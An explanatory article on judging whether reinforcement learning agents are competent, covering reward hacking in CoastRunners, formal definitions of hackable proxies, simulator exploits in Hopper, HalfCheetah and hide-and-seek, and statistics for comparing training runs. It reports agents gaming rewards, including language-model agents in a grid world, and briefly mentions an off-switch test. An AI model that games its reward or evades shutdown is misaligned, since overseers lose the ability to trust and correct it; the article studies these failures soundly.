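# How to tell whether a reinforcement learning agent is competent at its goal

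## Goals, rewards and scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called the reward. Its best-known products, such as the Go program AlphaGo, play games, but engineers have also applied it to robots, data centers and the plasma inside fusion reactors. The usual evidence that a trained program works is a score, such as points in a game, the distance a simulated robot covers or the share of matches won. Scores are easy to collect and compare, but they are also easy to misread, because skill at the task is only one of several things that can produce a high score.

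Most people want to know whether the program is competent. A program is competent at a goal if it reliably achieves that goal in the situations that a claim of competence covers, including ones it never encountered in training.

### The learning loop

The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a maze, a physics simulator or a game. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number called the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

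One pass from start to finish, such as a race or a match, is an episode. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training aims at the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\tau$ is an episode that the policy produces. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over episodes, since both the policy and the environment can involve chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps gets a return of roughly 0.86 to 0.84, and an agent that wanders for hundreds of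 steps gets a return close to 0.

The designers pick a reward that they expect to track their intended goal, but the formula doesn't refer to that goal. Where the reward and the goal differ, the reward is a proxy.

### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in which the reward did not match the intended goal. CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the players' goal, used the score as the reward, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

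The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there instead of racing. It repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It also repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove in the wrong direction. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

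Circling scores higher than racing, so a stronger learner would only circle more reliably. If circling had scored lower, more training might have led the agent back to the course. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that should help a learner along the way, and explains that it changed which policy was optimal. The layout of the game mattered too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, doubt that the agent would have circled forever on a track with no lagoon or with targets in slightly different places. The problem arose from the rule "points for targets" together with targets that come back, so a designer who read only the rule would have had trouble spotting it.

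The agent was also skilled, since steering a boat to hit three targets in a row, each at the right moment, takes control and timing. The mistake is to infer from its higher score that it races better than humans. A second measurement, such as the share of the course completed, would have revealed this mistake immediately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore advises researchers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

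### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of failure into a definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, which captures the intended goal, and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy. Any policy then has two expected returns, $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi)$. For a given environment and a given set of policies, the pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

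$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) < J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

Some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. In CoastRunners, $\pi$ completes the course and $\pi'$ circles the lagoon.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but this proxy is unhackable because no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its reward and leave the owner worse off. Now suppose the reward counts only the attic. This proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. Small changes in what the owner values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic,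 bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a flat reward of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that choose actions with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. It is the sum of these discounted visit frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that combination. We can therefore picture each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, some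 small change to the policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other, and with every policy available there is room to make that change. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered. Nontrivial unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight possible cleaning plans.

So nearly every proxy in practical use is hackable in this sense, which makes the label a weak guide to any particular agent. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training process would ever come across. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing hand-built proxy rewards led to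 reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers actually face. It starts from a base policy, some existing way of behaving, and accepts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy then does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition, in slightly different symbols, as

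$$J_R(\pi^*_{\tilde{R}}) < J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi^*_{\tilde{R}}$ is the best policy for the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy. This fits CoastRunners well if ordinary human play is the base. For a person driving around the course, points and progress rise together, and OpenAI's assumption was a fair one. It failed for a policy that left the course, which no designer had in mind.

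### One agent, or the algorithm behind it

A score can describe a trained agent or the algorithm that produced it, and the two need different evidence. Patterson and colleagues define an algorithm as a process that produces agents by setting the starting conditions and the learning rule. Running the same algorithm twice usually produces two different agents, because the neural networks start from different random weights and each agent gathers its own training data by acting. One agent's high score is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm. Each complete training from one random starting point is called a training run, or seed. In Patterson and colleagues' analogy, an agent is an individual rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed is the rat's subspecies.

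An engineer who wants a controller for one particular robot cares about the individual policy, but researchers mostly do not. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) points out that a research benchmark is meant to test whether a method for obtaining policies works, and that hardly anyone needs an agent that is good at Atari games for its own sake.

To learn about one agent, a researcher freezes its policy and runs many episodes. To learn about the algorithm, the researcher has to train many agents. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the two kinds of variation separately, and simple arithmetic shows why one cannot stand in for the other. With $N$ training runs and $M$ test episodes for each, the variance of the average score is

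$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{NM}.$$

Testing on more episodes shrinks only the second term. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) estimated both kinds of variance for a common design of ten runs with ten episodes each, and concluded that more episodes would bring only minor gains.

Within a single training run, the policy changes with every update and can get worse as well as better, so two laboratories could report different scores from the same run depending on which policy they report. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) examined the usual practices of reporting either the final policy or the best of those tested at intervals, and found that both policies can be much worse than the best one in the run.

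The CoastRunners result shows that an agent can learn the lagoon circuit through training and that the circuit scores well. It doesn't show how often training would lead to this behavior.

### Five ways for a score to mislead

A shortcut is any way of scoring well without the ability that a benchmark is there to measure. Shortcuts come in several forms, and luck can imitate them. The main explanations for a misleading score are these:

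- Reward hacking: the agent uses a gap between the reward and the intended goal, as the boat did in the lagoon.
- Environment exploit: the agent uses a flaw in the simulator, the game engine or the surrounding software.
- Goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one, so that a good training score hides a wrong goal.
- A test too easy to need the skill: a much simpler policy would score as well, as in some StarCraft unit battles that an agent can win without observing the battlefield.
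- Chance: a lucky set of episodes, or a lucky training run picked from several, gives a score that a repeat would not match.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the first two "necessarily fuzzy". They recount a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues in which one team of simulated agents hid and another searched. The searchers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The reward was sound, but the simulated physics was faulty. In an earlier version, the playing field had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the field and also added a penalty for leaving it, so the problem could be classed as a fault in either the simulator or the reward. The distinction is still useful because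 it helps the designer decide which of the two to change. For suspected simulator bugs, the *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook suggests trying a scripted policy. If a few hand-written commands reproduce the impossible behavior, learning played little part in it.

Goal misgeneralization differs from both because it can occur even when the reward and the simulator have no faults. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to features that correlate with the reward in the training environment but not elsewhere. An agent that learned to pursue such a feature looks the same as one that learned the goal until the environment changes.

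### Plain lack of skill

Some agents fail because they cannot do the task. This differs from all five explanations above, but is hardest to distinguish from goal misgeneralization, where the agent also fails at the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term capability misgeneralization for an agent that acts incompetently in a new situation, and reserves goal misgeneralization for one that competently pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is stricter, requiring the agent to have the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Better planning would help an incompetent agent, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal worse by helping it pursue that goal more effectively.

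A recent imitation of the boat race shows how easily lack of skill can be mistaken for reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a small grid world, drawn in text characters, in which a boat should follow arrow tiles around a circuit. The prompts did not state the objective or the reward rules. They recorded both the observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward for what the designers want. GPT-5-mini got stuck in a loop between two cells, stepping onto an arrow tile and straight back off, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

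| Model | Behavior | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Two-cell loop | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Laps of the circuit | 24.07 | 48.42 |

The grid-world loop is closer to a failure to work out the task than to reward hacking, although Çağatan and Zhao call it that and it resembles the loop in the CoastRunners lagoon. The looping model earned less than half the observed reward of the model that did laps, so laps were the better policy by both the observed and the hidden reward. A more capable maximizer of the observed reward would have abandoned the loop, whereas in CoastRunners it would have kept looping. Results from a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, fit this reading. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its observed reward rose from −19.94 to 6.82 and its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96.

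Hidden measures can also mislead. Another of these grid worlds tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward there because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

The CoastRunners agent never finished the race, but it had no incentive to, so its score cannot show whether it could have. Retraining with a reward for finishing would show whether the algorithm can produce an agent that finishes, but not whether the original agent could have finished.

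### Two kinds of testbed

Much of the evidence on competence comes from two families of tasks. One is continuous control, in which the agent moves a simulated body by applying forces at its joints, so each action is a list of numbers, one per joint. A typical body is the Hopper, a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, which Voelcker and colleagues use as their case study. In the version from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of environments, the agent controls three hinges. Its reward adds a bonus for staying roughly upright to a bonus for forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for large forces. The intended goal is to hop forward, but no term in the reward specifically rewards hopping. In continuous control tasks, the reward and the simulated physics are the first places to look for a shortcut.

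The other family is real-time strategy games, here StarCraft II and Dota 2. Each side directs many units at once and sees only the parts of the map near its own forces. Unlike CoastRunners, these games offer a reward that nearly coincides with the goal, which is 1 for a win and nothing, or a penalty, for a loss. But this reward arrives only once, after thousands of actions, so an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which brings back the risk of a hackable proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe this problem in NetHack, a dungeon game so hard to complete that researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. Many high-scoring entries in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels to kill monsters and made no progress toward the end of the game.

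In a strategy game, unlike in the Hopper, the result depends on the opponent, so scores can mislead even when the reward is purely for winning or losing. An agent might win nine games in ten by exploiting one habit of the computer player that comes with the game. Many agents train by self-play, against current or past copies of themselves, and can become very good at beating opponents who share their weaknesses. Anyone reporting a win rate should therefore describe the opponents and state whether they had the chance to study the agent and adapt.

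## Simulated walking robots and what their scores measure

A simulated walking robot usually has no opponent, so its score depends on the reward formula, the physics simulator and the rule for what happens when it falls. The one-legged Hopper shows how much these choices matter. Researchers use two versions of it, one from OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of continuous control tasks from 2018. Both run on the MuJoCo physics engine, and in both the robot should hop forward without toppling. A score of 1,000 is perfect in the DeepMind version, but a robot in the Gym version can score 1,000 by standing still.

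### Two ways to score a hop

Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the current form of the Gym version, gives the reward at each step as

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2.$$

The 1 is a bonus for being "healthy", $v_t$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and $a_t$ is the list of three joint commands, each between −1 and 1. The Hopper is healthy as long as its torso stays above 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. The episode ends when the Hopper stops being healthy or after 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each, which is eight seconds.

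A Hopper that balances on the spot for a whole episode receives the bonus of 1 at each of the 1,000 steps and no reward for speed. The penalty for effort is at most 0.003 per step, or 3 in total, so its return is between 997 and 1,000. That is about a quarter of the reward threshold of 3,800 that Gymnasium lists for the task.

The speed terms add up to the distance travelled divided by 0.008, which is 125 points per metre. Ignoring effort,

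$$\text{return} \approx \text{steps upright} + 125 \times \text{metres travelled}.$$

A Hopper earns as much for staying upright for the full eight seconds as for travelling eight metres. To reach a return of 3,800 without falling, it has to cover 22.4 metres, at an average of 2.8 metres per second. A Hopper that moves at this speed from the start but falls after 263 steps, just over two seconds, gets about 1,000, the same as one that stands still for the full eight seconds. The return alone can't distinguish these two, but the episode length or the distance covered would. The current version of the environment also outputs each reward term separately.

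Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, wanted scores that are easier to interpret. Almost all their tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with values near 1 at or near the goal. They measure performance over 1,000 steps, so learning curves for different tasks share a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their Hopper has separate tasks for standing and hopping, and the hopping task rewards both torso height and forward speed. Designers can average or multiply such terms and keep the reward between 0 and 1, but only an average would give a motionless Hopper credit for its height.

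| | OpenAI Gym | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4 |
| Starting position | Upright, with slight random variation | Random |
| Reward per step | 1 + speed − small effort cost | 0 to 1, for height and speed |
| After a fall | Episode ends | Episode continues, with no reward while the robot is down |
| Return of 1,000 | Possible by standing still | The maximum |

### Four algorithms and three Hoppers

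Voelcker and colleagues start from the modest requirement that an algorithm that does well on one benchmark should also do well on others with similar objectives. To test this, they trained algorithms from scratch on each version of the Hopper rather than transferring a trained policy between them, which would not have worked because the two robots have different joints.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm, learns a policy directly from trial and error. Model-based Policy Optimization (MBPO) and Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learn to predict how the robot will move, and use those predictions in training. All three were first tested on the Gym version. Voelcker and colleagues added a third Hopper, the Gym version without the rule that ends an episode early, to find out whether that rule explained any difference. They trained with 30 seeds, so a few unlucky runs are unlikely to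 explain large gaps.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without the early end | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | Similar to Gym | Struggles |
| MBPO | Level with SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | Level with SAC or better | Similar to Gym | No reward |

The ranking changes along with the scores. A researcher who tested only on Gym would conclude that learning a model does no harm to the algorithm and may help, but testing only on DeepMind Control would suggest that it severely hurts its performance.

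The lack of early termination, the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, is an obvious possible cause of these failures. An untrained Hopper falls almost at once, and if the episode continues, most of its experience comes from lying on the floor. This may well explain MBPO's failure, since MBPO struggled as soon as the rule was removed. It cannot fully explain ALM's, because ALM did about as well on Gym without the rule and still earned no reward on DeepMind Control. SAC shows the same pattern less strongly.

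The modified Gym version also differs from DeepMind Control in ways whose effects the experiment did not separate. It keeps Gym's three-joint body and upright start. It also keeps the reward for speed after a fall, so a Hopper on the ground can still earn reward by moving forward, whereas the DeepMind version gives a fallen robot nothing. Voelcker and colleagues describe the DeepMind reward as effectively sparser for this reason. Any of these differences, alone or together, could account for ALM's failure.

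The two robots have different joints and observations, which arguably makes them different problems. Voelcker and colleagues accept the differences but think they should not matter this much to a method meant for control problems in general. A more serious limitation is that they used the same settings everywhere, taken from the original papers or standard code. They did try moderate tuning, but it did not fix the failures of MBPO or ALM on DeepMind Control. Because of the algorithms they chose, the test also shows only that methods developed on Gym can fail on DeepMind Control, not whether methods developed on DeepMind Control would fail on Gym.

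Newer algorithms do better on the DeepMind version of Hopper. The recent methods that Voelcker and colleagues knew of in 2024 reached at most roughly 500 of the 1,000 points. One of these, TD-MPC2, also learns a model, so the failures of MBPO and ALM do not rule out model-based learning in general. But Voelcker and colleagues did not run TD-MPC2 on the Gym version, where it might have needed substantial changes to handle early termination, so its result does not show whether the same method can handle both versions. A score of 500 is also ambiguous, because an agent could get it by earning full reward for half the episode or half the reward throughout.

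### Skills that turned into poses

The fourth algorithm, Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), ignores the task's reward. It trains one policy to produce a set of different behaviors, called skills, in the hope that some will be useful later. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to identify from the robot's state which skill is running. The policy earns reward when the discriminator can identify the skill easily. "Diversity Is All You Need" reports a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym Hopper.

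Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepMind Control with 20 skills. In almost all the skills they show, the Hopper moved into a contorted position within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. This is a good solution to DIAYN's objective, because the discriminator can easily distinguish static positions that differ, so the robot does not have to move once it has reached one. In Gym, a position with the torso on the floor would end the episode, so a skill can last only if the robot keeps its balance.

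The evidence here is more limited than for the other algorithms, consisting of images of eight skills from one training run of Voelcker and colleagues' reimplementation of DIAYN. But the mechanism is easy to follow, and it means that the original result was partly due to Gym's falling rule. A paper that described only the algorithm would leave out this rule, which DIAYN needs to work as intended.

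### What happens after a fall

Ending an episode early works like a change to the reward, because the agent doesn't receive the rewards from the remaining steps. It learns to avoid the ending if those rewards would have been positive overall, and to seek it if they would have been negative. Irpan (2018) repeats a colleague's story about an agent that was learning to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, while staying usually brought negative reward, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible.

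Gym's Hopper has the opposite incentive, since each step upright earns at least 0.997 even without movement. This discourages falling, but it also rewards standing still. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports this difficulty in its walking tasks, which include a Hopper with the same bonus of 1 per step. Before a robot can move far without falling, it can settle into staying in place or diving slowly forward. Both are local optima, meaning small changes to the behavior lower the score even though a very different behavior would score much higher.

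HalfCheetah, another common test robot, is a flat, two-legged figure with six joints under the agent's control. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, its reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and its episode always runs for the full 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls. A HalfCheetah that lands on its back can therefore keep earning reward by moving forward.

Irpan tried to train a simulated robot to run, but it learned to travel on its back. His best guess is that the agent first learned from random movements that falling forward was better than standing still, then found that one burst of force during the fall produced a backflip, which earned slightly more reward. He thinks that once it could flip reliably, pushing itself along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running.

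Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) observed the same behavior in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* and found a way to overcome it. They were comparing ways to make an agent try new things, using a learning algorithm called DDPG. Most such methods add random noise to each action. Theirs adds noise to the policy network's weights at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end, so the agent responds to the same situation in the same altered way each time. This lets the robot keep up a new style of movement long enough to test it, whereas independent noise at every step might only make it twitch.

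On HalfCheetah, agents trained with action noise or no noise soon flipped onto their backs and "wiggled" forward. Agents trained with noise in the weights started out similarly but then abandoned the wiggle and finished with significantly higher returns than all the others. The wiggle is therefore not the best way to earn HalfCheetah's reward, and unlike the lagoon circuit in CoastRunners, it disappears when the learner gets better. Irpan makes the same distinction. He reserves "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more than the intended one, and considers poor local optima much more common.

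Researchers can rule out the upside-down gait in several ways. One is to treat flipping over as a failure, whereas the Gym version treats it as ordinary movement. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a study of robots that learn with few resets, does this in a modified HalfCheetah that has to match changing target speeds. The study labels any state in which the robot has flipped onto its back as irreversible, and the robot returns to its feet only if the agent requests a reset.

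*FlowOpt Policy* (2026) changes the objective instead. It describes the HalfCheetah task as a running gait and adds penalties for a low torso and for tilting to the usual terms for speed and effort. The tilt penalty is three times the square of the pitch angle in radians. A robot on its back has a pitch of about $\pi$, so it loses about $3\pi^2$, or nearly 30 points, per step, while each metre per second of speed adds 1 point. An upside-down robot would have to run about 30 metres per second faster than an upright one to offset the penalty. The penalty is small for small tilts, so it still allows ordinary running.

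### The humanoid that slid on its hips

An episode with the simulated humanoid, a two-legged robot shaped roughly like a person, usually ends if the robot's torso drops below a set height. The robot then returns to its starting position. Dharna and colleagues explain that this rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and thrash on the floor for the rest of the episode. The penalties from the thrashing would count against the earlier good steps, making it harder for the algorithm to identify which actions to reinforce.

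The rule also excludes every way of moving that starts with a fall. Batra and colleagues, whose first-hand account appears in the same collection, removed it. They were using PPGA, an algorithm that searches for varied gaits and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that zero for both feet was impossible, since a walking robot has to step on something. Without the height limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

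The sliding result shows that humanoids trained under the usual height limit stay upright partly because the environment ends the episode when they don't. It does not establish that sliding is the best way for a humanoid to earn reward, since PPGA collects unusual behaviors on purpose and the account does not compare the speeds of sliding and walking.

### Flaws in the physics

A rule about falling is a deliberate choice, but simulators also contain errors that nobody chose. MuJoCo calculates movement in small time steps. Longer steps make the simulated physics more likely to become unstable, while shorter steps take more computation. Tassa and colleagues warn that learning agents are especially good at finding such instabilities. They cite a 1994 remark by Karl Sims, who found that his evolved virtual creatures would sooner or later use any bug that leaks energy into the simulation, even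 a rounding error, to move.

Nobody can play a Hopper by controlling its joints, so people could not test the DeepMind suite by hand, as they had tested Atari games. DeepMind's researchers used learning agents instead. They ran a variety of agents on every task and revised the design until the physics seemed stable and at least one agent solved the task properly. They put tasks that no agent could solve into a separate set. This testing finds only the flaws that the agents of the day could find, and a stronger agent may find more.

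Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) ran into this limit on the Gym version of HalfCheetah in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a program to search for good training settings, judging each candidate by the agent's recent returns. The resulting agents did far better than agents trained with settings human experts had picked by hand. One was so successful that, in their words, it "breaks down" the simulator. During evaluation, a bug in MuJoCo caused a numerical overflow, in which a number grows too large for the computer to represent. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success for their method, but scores from that point on are a poor measure of running, whether the agent was using the bug or had merely become fast enough to trigger it. The search also adds a second layer of selection for high scores, so it will favor training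 runs that hit on a flaw, even if such runs are rare.

The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues, also simulated in MuJoCo, exploited two separate flaws in their environment. One was that agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, which let seekers move a box while standing on it, a tactic called box surfing. Seekers began surfing after hiders locked the ramps in place to stop them climbing over the walls. The seekers could still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box.

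The other flaw was an error in how MuJoCo keeps solid objects apart. Hiders could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner of the playing area at the right angle. Unlike surfing, this trick did not depend on the designers' decision about how agents move. Both tricks would have raised the win rate of the side using them, which in one sense reflected better play, because the ramp trick helped hiders stay hidden and surfing helped seekers find them. Baker and colleagues had hoped for strategies that a person might try, and they noticed the difference by watching the agents.

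### Whether an odd gait is competent

One could defend all these robots by arguing that if the task is only to move fast, style is irrelevant, and an observer who objects to a robot on its back is adding a requirement after the fact. The published task descriptions partly support this defense. Duan and colleagues state the goal of all their locomotion tasks as moving forward as quickly as possible, and Gymnasium describes HalfCheetah in nearly the same words. Tassa and colleagues list running backwards or sideways among the possible solutions for their humanoid, and they regard this freedom as useful for studying how agents explore. But Irpan and *FlowOpt Policy* both take the goal of HalfCheetah to be a running gait.

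The defense of the wiggling HalfCheetah fails even if speed is all that matters, because Plappert and colleagues' other agents scored significantly higher under a reward that combines speed with a penalty for effort. An agent stuck on its back is therefore poor at the task as its defenders define it. The defense would be much stronger for a strange gait that was faster than every upright one. An agent with that gait would be competent at moving fast in that simulator, and anyone who wanted it to run on its feet would have to specify that in the reward, the falling rule or the description of the benchmark.

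The sliding humanoid is evidence that PPGA can discover unexpected ways to move, but not that the robot has learned to walk. An engineer with a physical humanoid would probably also object to a controller that drags the machine along the floor on its hips, even if it moved quickly. The box-surfing seekers were competent at finding hiders in their simulated world, but that claim doesn't extend to the real world, because their method depends on a force that a seeker standing on a real box could not produce.

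An average return does not distinguish a group of HalfCheetah agents that all end up on their backs from a group that runs upright but slowly. This matters even when the score is meant to describe the learning algorithm rather than any one agent, because a group that all ends up on its back shows a weakness in how the algorithm explores. A benchmark meant to measure running could report the share of each episode that the robot spent upright alongside its speed. This would take little extra work, because a simulator has the robot's full state at every step. The angle of the torso is among HalfCheetah's standard observations, and PPGA already records how long each foot is on the ground.

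## How many training runs a comparison needs

Papers that introduce a learning algorithm usually include a table in which its average score beats those of earlier algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) asked how many of these algorithms would still win if researchers retrained every agent from new random starting points. Their main examples were Atari games and six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

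### Nine algorithms on six tasks

The DeepMind Control comparison covered nine algorithms after 100,000 and 500,000 training steps. The papers behind eight of them had claimed an improvement over at least one of the others. Such papers typically compared mean scores on each task and ignored how much the scores varied. Agarwal and colleagues used results from ten runs per task, where three to ten was usual in the field, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each algorithm's average score. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true average.

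For most of the algorithms, the intervals overlapped heavily. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how likely each algorithm was to rank first, second and so on. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had been reported to beat, and none consistently ranked first across all six tasks. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

When intervals overlap, a claimed improvement is unproven but may still be real. On Atari, the advantage of an algorithm called SPR over one called DER was unclear with 5 to 15 runs per game but clear with more. Some of the DeepMind Control improvements may also be real but too small to detect with ten runs.

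Agarwal and colleagues tested five algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They trained each algorithm 100 times per game, then drew small sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Scores are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. With five runs per game, the confidence interval for one algorithm's improvement in median score over another, DER, ran from 0.01 to 0.21, so the true gain could be negligible or large. For another pair it ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so either algorithm could be better. Even when they compared one algorithm, SPR, with itself, using 100 runs on each side, the two medians could differ by 20%.

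| Benchmark | Published claim | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | Eight algorithms each beat at least one other | Most do not consistently rank above those they claimed to beat |
| Atari 100k | CURL beats DER | DER is probably better |
| Atari, full-length training | M-IQN beats Rainbow | The intervals overlap heavily |
| Procgen, a set of 16 games | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of scoring higher on a random game |

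More runs would not have corrected the CURL result, because its developers had reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL. The developers of another algorithm, SUNRISE, had tried eight settings on each game and kept the best. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a setting that had no effect and keeping the best of eight results. This alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

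### Resampling the runs

Most of these intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by reusing existing runs. Suppose that eight training runs on one task score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.70. The researcher draws eight scores at random from this list, putting each one back before the next draw, so some scores may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the mean of the new list, repeats the process thousands of times, and discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the means. The remaining range is the 95% interval, which for these eight runs is roughly 0.45 to 0.90. It is this wide largely because the number of failed runs varies from one new list to the next. About one list in ten contains neither of the two failed runs, while others contain three or four failures.

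For a benchmark with several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues resample each task's runs separately, then calculate the overall score. Six tasks with ten runs each give sixty scores, so the overall score is more certain than the score for any one task. In their tests on Atari 100k, confidence intervals for overall scores were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Even 30 runs were often too few for a reliable interval around the mean score on a single game.

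The bootstrap can't reproduce a kind of failure that is missing from the original runs. Patterson and colleagues give the example of the DQN algorithm on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, where about 5% of runs go very badly. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. When that happens, the researcher reports a mean that is too high with an interval that is too narrow. In this case, Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean.

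### What the interquartile mean leaves out

A benchmark score also depends on how researchers combine the runs. The mean can be misleading on Atari because a few games allow very high scores. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, and this inflated their means. The median avoids this problem, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

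Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the scores that remain after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. For the eight runs above, the remaining scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.85.

The 0.85 leaves out both failed runs, and these matter most to a claim that the algorithm is reliable. If those two runs had scored 0.8 instead, the interquartile mean would be exactly the same:

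| Summary | With two failed runs | With both replaced by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Optimality gap | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 75% | 100% |

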